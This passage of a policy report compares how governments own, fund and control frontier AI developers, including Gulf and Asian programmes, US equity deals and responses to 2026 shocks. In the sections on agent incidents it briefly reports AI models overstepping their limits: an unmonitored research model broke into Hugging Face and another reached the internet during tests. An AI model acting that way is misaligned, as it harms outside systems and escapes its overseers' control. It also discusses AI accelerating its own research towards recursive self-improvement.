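The 1954 law, which licensed private firms and kept weapons in government hands, may therefore be a better guide for AI than the 1946 monopoly. But it relied on a fairly clear line between reactors and bombs. A similar line is hard to draw for AI, because the same model can write a company's software and attack a power grid.

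### State money and American chips in the Gulf

Governments that fund developers often say they want "sovereign AI". *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) defines this as a country's capacity to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and commercial networks. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and energy but depend on other countries for chips.

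The UAE's best-known models come from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. In September 2023 it published Falcon 180B, which briefly led Hugging Face's ranking of open models. The institute trained its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute gives:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That was a large run for its time, but it used about a fifth of the compute behind China's largest models in October 2026. The institute's later models were mostly much smaller. The largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

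G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, combines state and private interests. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In September 2025, G42 and a state university released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model is described as "sovereign", but they built it on open Qwen weights from Alibaba, a Chinese company.

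Saudi Arabia put its main AI businesses into one company, Humain, in May 2025. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns the company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Humain develops the Arabic-language ALLaM models and is building large data centres. In early 2026 it invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI.

The US government controls the supply of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The Saudi state owns Humain outright, and the crown prince can replace its managers and choose what they train, but the state's control over the company's future is limited because Humain needs the Commerce Department's approval to buy more of these chips.

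American developers also depend partly on the Gulf, because they want its capital and electricity. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment fund, co-led OpenAI's funding round in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. The fund therefore owns part of OpenAI, in which the US government has no stake.

### Public competitions and public compute in Asia

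South Korea funds private developers and makes them compete for its support. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build national models: Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It offered them chips, data and help with hiring, from a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). The aim was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months and narrow them to the best two by 2027.

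The first review, in January 2026, eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used an image-processing component of Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the requirement to build the model independently. The ministry could therefore impose a technical choice on a private company in which it held no stake by threatening to withdraw support. Naver could still develop and sell the model with its own money.

LG's K-EXAONE, a 236-billion-parameter model, did best in that review. LG reported that the model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the leading American models scored about 50. The index is a crude measure of progress towards the 95% target, but the gap was clearly large. Funding helps explain the gap, since the whole Korean budget is about 4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

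India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The programme subsidises access to a shared pool of chips. In April 2025 it selected Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Sarvam presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

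The Indian government may take a small stake in Sarvam in return for public support, according to reports cited in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Kalash considers the size of the stake less important than the principle that the public could claim part of a model's value if public compute helped create it.

Suppose a government lends a start-up 4,096 chips for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, in exchange for shares. At $2 per chip-hour, the loan is worth about $36 million. If the start-up is worth $1 billion, a fair exchange would give the government a 3.6% stake. A stake that small would bring some profit if the start-up succeeded, but very little control. The government would have more influence through deciding whether to lend the chips again.

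### What Washington has bought and what it has discussed

The Trump administration has bought shares in many companies, but apparently none in a frontier developer. Its largest purchase was a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump suggested the deal to Intel's chief executive days after calling for him to resign. According to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the Biden administration had already committed the money and that the shares would carry no voting or governance rights.

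The administration has also gained power or revenue without buying ordinary shares. It took a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the administration arranged to receive 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chip sales to China.

Counts of these deals include some that are not final. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 41 companies, with 15 deals closed, four partly closed and 22 only announced.

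| Company | What the government would hold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, without votes | Bought in August 2025 |
| US Steel | Golden share with some vetoes | In force since 2025 |
| IBM and other quantum-computing firms | Shares in return for grants | Announced, with most deals still open |
| OpenAI | Perhaps 5%, as a donation | Discussed, with no public agreement |
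| Nvidia | No terms given | Trump said he would have "loved" a stake but had legal concerns |
| The largest AI companies | 50%, with votes and board seats | Proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, not law |

The idea of a public stake in OpenAI came from the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting it privately to officials since early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay returns directly to citizens. Trump confirmed on 5 June that his administration was considering stakes in AI companies, saying the American public would become "a partner". In Nolan (2026), *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, industry sources guess that companies would donate stakes of between 1% and 5%. Nolan also relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic was not discussing a stake.

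According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 2 July that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's spring valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would receive about $5 a year. For now, the fund would have to sell shares to pay even that, because OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026 and has no profits to distribute.

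Sanders goes much further with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. The public fund would vote those shares and appoint directors, so it could probably block major decisions by management. OpenAI's plan left open whether the government would have a vote. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that Altman met Sanders soon after the senator announced his plan, but the two proposals share little except the term "ownership".

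Either plan would probably need approval from Congress. Nolan quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks the administration would need Congress's approval to hold donated shares or would have to route them through a government-affiliated body. The Senate's defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

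Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, plan to investigate the government's existing stakes, though some would like to use them. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, as saying that holdings in the AI supply chain could give leverage to a president who "wants to seriously regulate this industry".

### The soft-nationalisation forecast

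*Soft Nationalization* predicted in 2024 that the US government would gain control over developers gradually and take them over only as a last resort. It lists 13 groups of policy levers, each with options that range from mild to severe. Convergence Analysis did not recommend using any of them. Events since then allow a rough check:

| Lever | Options, from mild to severe | Federal action by December 2026 |
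|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring, inspections, officials inside developers | Voluntary testing before release |
| Management | Advisers, board seats, choice of executives | None |
| Joint projects | Contracts, shared research, merger into an agency | Contracts and special models such as Claude Gov |
| Limits on development | Reports, approval of training runs, licences, bans | Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025 |
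| Limits on customers | Customer lists, identity checks, blacklists, a state distributor | Officials helped decide who received new Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| Limits on uses | Reports of misuse, licences, bans on some uses | The Pentagon demanded fewer limits on its own use |
| Limits on compute | Reports, export controls, caps, state ownership | Tighter export controls, but no domestic cap |
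| Staff | Clearances, travel limits, compulsory state employment | Clearances for secret work, and a brief bar on Anthropic's foreign staff using two models |
| Research | Classification, export controls, state ownership of inventions | A classified test decides which models count as "covered" |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports, required practices, audits | Voluntary promises in the White House Accord |
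| Containment | Isolated testing, human approval, an off switch | No standing rule, though the June order took Fable 5 offline |
| Shareholding | Minority stake, golden share, majority, full purchase | Stakes in chipmakers, none in frontier developers |
| Profits and tax | Limits on profit shifting, special taxes, caps on returns | A share of some chip revenue, but no special tax on developers |

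The forecast correctly predicted that Washington would gain control without taking ownership. The clearest example is the government's influence over who may use a new model. The forecast was also right about export controls, though these had already begun in 2022. It was least accurate about how models may be used. It predicted that the government would restrict what people could do with powerful models, but the most serious dispute of 2026 began when Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of its models.

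The forecast also expected officials to combine levers into legally and practically feasible packages. In June they instead issued an order that stretched export law to cover an online service, then dropped it after 18 days. The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalisation may advance more through such improvised responses to crises than through legislation. But state control has also loosened in one respect, since the federal government has less formal power to demand information about training runs than it had in 2024.

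The list of levers is so broad that almost any federal action would fit on it. It includes government contracts as a mild lever, although the government buys software from thousands of companies without nationalising them. The number of levers in use is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecast was correct. A better test is whether officials can overrule a developer on an important decision. They did so over the release of Fable 5, but there is no public evidence that they have done so over a training run.

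Full nationalisation remains possible. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the US government towards it: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Something close to the first three happened in 2026. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, an unmonitored research model broke into Hugging Face, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. None of these led to a takeover. A government might still accept legal and financial burdens that look prohibitive today if it believed a company was about to build AI far more capable than people.

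### The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner argues for a government project largely on security grounds. He doubts that a start-up can protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service, and he thinks a technology this powerful should be under a chain of command that answers to an elected president. A government could also pay for strict security without worrying that a competitor would get ahead by spending the same money on research.

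The Manhattan Project casts doubt on the claim that nationalising AI development would protect its secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. A single AI project would also collect the most valuable research in one place, where one spy could take it. The government could instead require private developers to meet military security standards, as it already does with defence contractors. That would cost less than buying the companies, but the government would still need inspectors who understood the systems.

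A national project could end the race between American developers, but it might speed up a more dangerous one with China. Anthropic said competition was the reason it dropped its promise to pause, and a government that controlled all frontier training could order a delay. However, the government might be less willing to do so if it believed China was close behind. The Cairo Review warns that the more American developers look like part of a security programme, the more reason Beijing has to bring its own developers under closer control.

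The other main argument is about legitimacy. Chaudhry says that who captures AI's wealth is "fundamentally, a question of democratic governance". Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without paying their owners.

American law makes it very difficult for the government to take over a developer. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Ackerman sees nationalisation as a question of sovereignty, so he might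 reply that Congress should change the law. Congress could authorise the government to take over developers, but the government would still have to pay for them.

### Concentrated power and lost talent

A government developer would answer to elected leaders, but those leaders would also control a very powerful tool. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's proposal for government equity because he thought nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social controls. More bluntly, he called the proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

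In their 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean against centralisation, mainly because a single project would remove the check that competing developers place on one another. Anthropic, a private company, was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The managers of a state-owned developer could resign in protest, but their successors would probably comply.

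Supporters can answer that private ownership concentrates power too. A few executives already make decisions that affect millions of people, and voters cannot remove them. This is a good reason to want some public control, but not to give all of it to the executive branch. A law could divide authority over a national project between the president, Congress and an independent regulator, although secrecy would make it hard for Congress to know what it was supervising.

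A takeover might also drive away the people who build the models, as The Cairo Review warns of China. The United States could reduce the risk by copying the AEC, which let contractors employ the scientists. But AI researchers have more alternatives than nuclear physicists had in 1946, and many are foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance.

Adam Thierer worries more about competition than about staff. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, while markets discover this by trial and error. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is strong against a single government project, which would leave no rival to try a different approach. He also rejects a small, non-voting state stake,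 but his argument is less convincing there because the company's managers would still make those choices.

### An owner that also regulates

Even a small stake can create a conflict of interest. Suppose a public fund owns 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, and officials are considering whether to block a new model. If blocking it would cut OpenAI's share price by 20%, the fund would lose about $8.5 billion. A president who had promised voters a dividend from that fund might prefer to allow the release.

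The value of government shareholdings can change quickly. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the US government's Intel shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a fall in the market cut their value to about $41 billion.

Competitors would also have reason to worry. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. If it owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, every contract or export order that favoured OpenAI would look suspicious, even if officials had good reasons for it. A 5% stake in each company would reduce this problem but could give the government an interest in protecting them all from newcomers.

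Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that public stakes could create AI firms that are "too big to fail". A government that had promoted a developer's shares as a public asset would find it hard to let the developer go bankrupt. Taxpayers might then cover the losses after private investors had taken the earlier gains.

Kalash thinks careful design can prevent most of this. He wants an independent fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, to hold the shares. The fund would have few or no voting rights and no power over what models produce. The companies would get no protection from antitrust law, liability or safety rules, and no promise of a bailout. In his view, small stakes on these terms would give citizens a share of the profits and make the developers more acceptable to the public.

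These safeguards would protect regulators from direct pressure by the fund, but the president would still know that a strict decision could reduce the fund's value. They also limit what public ownership can achieve, because a fund without votes cannot make OpenAI delay a model or spend more on security. Votes would give the fund that power, but its managers would then share responsibility for the model's safety and have a reason to defend their own decisions when regulators investigated them.

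## How the arrangements compare and which adapted to shocks

A few governments own their developers, but most have to influence private firms, many of them foreign. In early December 2026, the five questions about ownership, access and authority have these answers:

| Arrangement | Who owns the developer? | Who sees a model before release? | Who can stop a training run? | Who can stop or condition a release? | Who can challenge that decision? |
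|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Private investors | Officials, if the developer agrees | The developer | The Commerce Department through export law, the White House through informal pressure | The developer or its customers, in court |
| California, New York and Illinois | Private investors | No state official | The developer | The developer, though California may gain a shutdown power | The developer, in court |
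| White House Accord | Private investors | Possibly an external auditor | The developer | The developer | No outsider |
| China | Founders and private investors, often with a small state stake | Internet regulators, for public chatbots | The developer, though officials influence its compute | Internet regulators at home, and the Commerce Ministry for exports if its draft becomes final | The developer, with little recourse |
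| European Union | Private investors, mostly American | Usually no official | The developer | The European Commission, mostly after release | The developer, before the Commission and in court |
| United Kingdom | Private investors, mostly American | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The developer | The developer | There is no official decision to challenge |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | The state or investors close to it | The owner | The owner, or Washington by withholding chips | The owner | The public has little recourse |
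| South Korea and India | Private investors, perhaps with a small state stake in India | The South Korean ministry, for models it reviews | The developer, or the government by withdrawing subsidised chips | The developer | A company can leave the programme |

The arrangements differ most in how they govern release and least in how they govern training. Outside the Gulf, none of these governments has a published procedure for halting a training run, although several could deny chips to a future run.

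Governments rarely have both knowledge of frontier models and authority over them, as the contrast between British testing and European law shows. The US government comes closest, but its access depends on the developer's agreement, and its power to block a release rests on a disputed reading of export law. Ownership gives Abu Dhabi and Riyadh full authority over their own developers but none over the most capable models, which other companies make.

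### What counts as adapting

A government adapts when it changes its rules, powers or practice in a way that addresses the problem and outlasts the emergency. Speed is the easiest part to measure, as the number of days between a shock becoming public and the government's first legally binding response.

A fast order can still fail to address the problem, so officials should be judged on more than speed. They should also fix what went wrong, correct their own mistakes, and leave behind a lasting rule or capacity, such as a trained testing team. Speed and these other aims can conflict, since a ministry that consults engineers for three months will act more slowly but may write a better rule.

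The table below counts the agent incidents from 31 July, by which time both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins.

| Shock | Response | Days | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Trump's executive order, 2 June | 56 | On agencies, not on developers |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | 66 | Yes, for 18 days |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | China's interim export registration, 16 October | 192 | Yes |
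| Agent incidents, 31 July | EU's first formal information requests, 24 August | 24 | Yes |
| Agent incidents, 31 July | White House Accord, 29 September | 60 | No |
| Agent incidents, 31 July | California's report on shutdowns and audits, 18 November | 110 | No |
| US overseas-compute rule, announced 16 November | Beijing's promise of countermeasures, 17 November | 1 | No |
| Reports on AI research, from 5 November | Revised bill in Congress, 19 November | 14 | No |
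| Reports on AI research, from 5 November | Anthropic's waiting period, 30 November | 25 | No |

The 24-day figure makes the EU look slightly more responsive than it was. The Commission's powers began on 2 August under a timetable set before the incidents, and one account dates the requests to 29 August. China's registration duty had several causes besides Mythos.

### Mythos Preview and the agent incidents

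The UK was the quickest to produce useful information about Mythos Preview. Its AI Security Institute already had staff, simulated networks and a working relationship with Anthropic, so it could publish measurements within the month. The institute had no power to act on those measurements, and ministers have not given it that power since.

The American export order was binding but poorly targeted, because it was aimed at foreigners and also cut off Americans. The Commerce Department corrected this in 18 days, which is fast for any government, but it did so by negotiating with one company and published no threshold for future cases. Beijing's response may last longer, but it keeps Chinese technology from leaving the country and does not protect a Chinese bank from an American model that is good at hacking.

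Developers were the first to react to the agent incidents because they could disconnect their own tools without asking anyone. OpenAI's first repairs were incomplete, since another of its models reached the internet in September. Its expanded monitoring will last as long as the company chooses to pay for it.

Governments had more trouble, because the failures happened inside companies during tests. Companies must answer the EU's questions, but a court may decide that the AI Act exempts this kind of testing. The White House Accord directly covers unintended hacking, but it is not binding. Governor Newsom of California came closest to correcting an earlier judgement when he reopened the question of audits and a kill switch, but lawmakers have not yet passed either.

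### The loss of overseas compute

The overseas-compute rule, an American policy choice, was a shock for China, and the Chinese government had apparently taken no countermeasures by early December. Training on Huawei's processors addresses the problem better than retaliation would, but developers had started that work before the rule.

China's Commerce Ministry may now have to reconsider its licensing plan for overseas data centres, which it published 34 days before the rule took effect. Two or three weeks is too short to judge China's response, and the full effect will not be clear before the grace period for existing data centres ends in February.

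### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

In November, evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that AI models were speeding up the research that produces their successors. If this went far enough, it could lead to recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, compute figures and staff surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 employees.

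METR's main measure, an index combining Anthropic's scores on many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

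The result depends heavily on method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

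Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 in a document that left out the newest models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, but calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

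Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Both numbers could still be roughly right. Suppose AI makes 55% of a project 12 times as fast, and the other 45% consists of waiting for experiments that AI cannot hurry. The project then takes this fraction of its former time:

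0.45 + (0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.50

The project finishes twice as fast, even though the researchers feel 12 times as productive for more than half of it.

The most important uncertainty is whether the acceleration will compound. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in this finding. At Anthropic, people still lead the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. A year of faster growth is a weak basis for predicting what happens when that changes. However, forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration. According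 to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What Anthropic withheld and what it changed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable ground for keeping research methods from competitors, but not for keeping them from government officials with security clearances.

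Anthropic's own reports had been less informative. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it said it was "plausible" that the overall effect exceeded two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low, but it would have left readers more certain than the company was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

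This was the second such criticism in six months. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic introduced regular public risk reports when it dropped its promise to pause, so these gaps weaken part of what replaced that promise.

Cotra points out that Anthropic can cross the automated-research threshold in its safety policy by expecting progress to double in speed, even if it has not yet observed this. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it told American securities regulators that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the company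 based its determination on the models it expects to build.

Crossing the threshold did not force Anthropic to stop, because its remaining promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. OpenAI's progress makes that hard to claim. On 30 November Amodei announced a voluntary measure instead. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. It has also delayed pre-training of its next model until January. Amodei said the 14-day wait could grow over time and called for 60 to 90 days.

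The waiting period fits the problem well because it applies to internal use, which rules on public release do not cover. Its effect will probably be modest, because Anthropic has recently finished a new model about every six weeks. A 14-day wait would take up roughly a third of each interval, and staff could keep using the previous model during it.

### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

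OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The effect could be large, because agents complete 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. Suppose researchers first divide their requests equally between these two kinds of work, and later make three-quarters of them monitoring tasks:

- **Before:** (0.50 × 79%) + (0.50 × 25%) = 52%
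- **After:** (0.75 × 79%) + (0.25 × 25%) = 65.5%

The success rate rises by more than 13 percentage points without any improvement in the model. The same effect could explain some of the real increase, but probably not all of it, since researchers also used agents far more. In October the average researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

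People still supplied most of the ideas. Pre-training researchers credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the November report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", while one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

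The two companies' figures measure different things. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while OpenAI counted completed tasks. A doubled success rate does not mean that research is going twice as fast, because the hardest remaining tasks may still limit the overall pace. OpenAI also did its own measurement, whereas Anthropic let outsiders examine its data.

Nearly a month after METR published, no government appears to have taken binding action in response. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for mandatory safety rules in September (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*), and the company called for mandatory reporting in its November report. California's proposed cap on automated research is the official proposal that fits best, but Newsom commissioned the study before METR had finished its work. In Congress, the revised FRONTIER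 Act would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Congress could act sooner by demanding information. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and the blogger thezvi supports the idea. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence the public report lacks.

### Exploring new technology and scaling it up

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that decentralised systems are better at exploring new technology, because an inventor rejected by one backer can go to another. He argues that centralised systems are better at scaling up technology that already works, because officials can concentrate money and labour on a known goal. A country that does well in one phase may therefore struggle in the next if its institutions do not change.

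Nobody yet knows which method of overseeing AI agents works. On Frey's account, the United States should produce the widest range of ideas at this exploratory stage, and it has. Within a few months, Americans have proposed or tried export orders, private evaluators, shutdown powers, research caps and waiting periods. China should do better once the goal is clear, as with replacing Nvidia's chips.

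But Frey's categories are hard to apply before the outcome is known. The Manhattan Project was centralised but explored a great deal, while China has dozens of competing AI developers under a centralised state. Frey also writes mainly about innovation. A new product can succeed if one investor backs it, but a safety rule needs a majority in a legislature or an official willing to enforce it. The American system has been good at producing proposals for such rules but slow to adopt them.

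### Conflict over who pays for a shock

The economist Dani Rodrik studied why some countries recovered from the economic shocks of the 1970s while others stopped growing for years. In *Where Did All the Growth Go?* (1999), he compared each country's growth per head in 1975–89 with its growth in 1960–75. He measured the shock by how much the country's export and import prices fluctuated and how much it traded. He used income inequality and ethnic division as signs of underlying social conflict. He judged the strength of institutions by measures such as the rule of law, democratic rights and spending on social insurance.

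His argument can be written roughly as:

growth lost = size of shock × social conflict ÷ strength of institutions

If two countries suffer the same shock and have equally divided societies, but one has institutions twice as strong, that country should lose half as much growth. Strong institutions help because they settle who bears the cost, so the government can cut spending or devalue the currency before the crisis gets worse. Rodrik's statistical estimates pointed in this direction. Growth fell most in divided countries with weak institutions, and policies in place before the shock, such as openness to trade, explained little of the difference.

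The disputes of 2026 were also partly about who would lose from each measure. A pause costs developers revenue, a shutdown disrupts their customers, and preemption takes power from the states. The United States has strong courts and legislatures for settling such conflicts, but two courts disagreed about Anthropic, and Congress has not settled the argument over state laws. Rodrik's account would predict an eventual, perhaps slow, settlement there, and more trouble in China if the compute rule sets developers, ministries and investors against one another, because China has few independent institutions for settling disputes. There is little public sign of such a conflict so far.

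The main objection to Rodrik's study is that economic collapse may have weakened institutions, rather than weak institutions causing the collapse. Some of his measures of institutions date from the 1980s, after the shocks. The study also covers 15 years of economic growth, so its findings may not apply to a few months of AI policy.

### Bargaining in small open states

In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), the political scientist Peter Katzenstein studied seven countries that depended on markets they could not control: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Because they relied on trade, shielding their industries from foreign competition would have been too costly. Instead, governments, employers and trade unions bargained continually over how to adjust. A declining industry might shrink while the government paid to retrain its workers, so those who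 lost from the change had less reason to block it.

Most countries now depend on foreign AI in a similar way. The UK is much larger than Katzenstein's cases, but its testing arrangement has some of the same features. Officials get early access by offering developers useful work, and both sides want the relationship to continue. But a bargain with a foreign company such as Anthropic is less secure than one between domestic groups, because Anthropic has to obey the US government first.

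Critics of Katzenstein's theory point out that these arrangements grew out of the depression and war of the 1930s and 1940s and depended on unusually well-organised unions and employers. Few countries could copy them, and other small economies, such as Singapore, adapted with far more state direction. In AI policy, the workers and customers who might lose out are mostly absent from the negotiations.

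### Whether state control explains the pattern

How well each arrangement adapted did not match its degree of state control, which is highest in China and the Gulf states and lowest in the UK. The UK had almost no legal power but produced the fastest useful evidence on Mythos Preview. China controls its developers' owners, staff and exports, but it had no quick replacement for foreign chips. State control seems to help a government act quickly, as with the Fable 5 order, but the government also needs to know what to order.

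Where a developer is based explains some of the differences. The US government could reach Anthropic with one letter, while the European Commission could only threaten to close the EU market. Location also makes the responses to Mythos hard to compare. US officials had to decide what to do about a domestic company they could contact directly, while other governments first had to find out what the model could do and whether they would be allowed to use it. With the overseas-compute rule, by contrast, the United States chose the timing and China had to react.

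Technical expertise explains the quality of responses better than legal power does. In 11 weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff learned more about Anthropic's acceleration than any government has published. The team needed Anthropic's permission, and the company decided what they could tell the public.

Elections may explain some of the timing. President Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterms, and the bills in Congress gained support after voters showed concern about AI. Newsom leaves office in January, which gives him a reason to demand legislation within 30 days regardless of what METR found.

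Four overlapping shocks in eight months are too few to separate these explanations. Worries about Mythos affected later responses, and the agent incidents were still under investigation when the research reports appeared. China's internal decisions are also much harder to see than America's. Even the measured response time depends on the starting point. The export order came 66 days after Mythos Preview but only three days after the release of Fable 5, so the same government can look slow or fast. The cases are enough to reject the claim that more state control always produces better adaptation, which one good counterexample can refute. They cannot show that less control is better, or that an arrangement that did well in 2026 would cope with a larger shock.

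## Theories of state power applied to privately held AI

The degree of state control was a poor predictor of which governments coped with the shocks of 2026, partly because the term "state control" covers several different powers. A government may be able to give orders but not check the results, or it may know a great deal but have no right to act. Social scientists developed theories about these differences long before frontier models existed, using cases as different as Roman emperors and Japanese computer makers.

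### Mann's two kinds of state power

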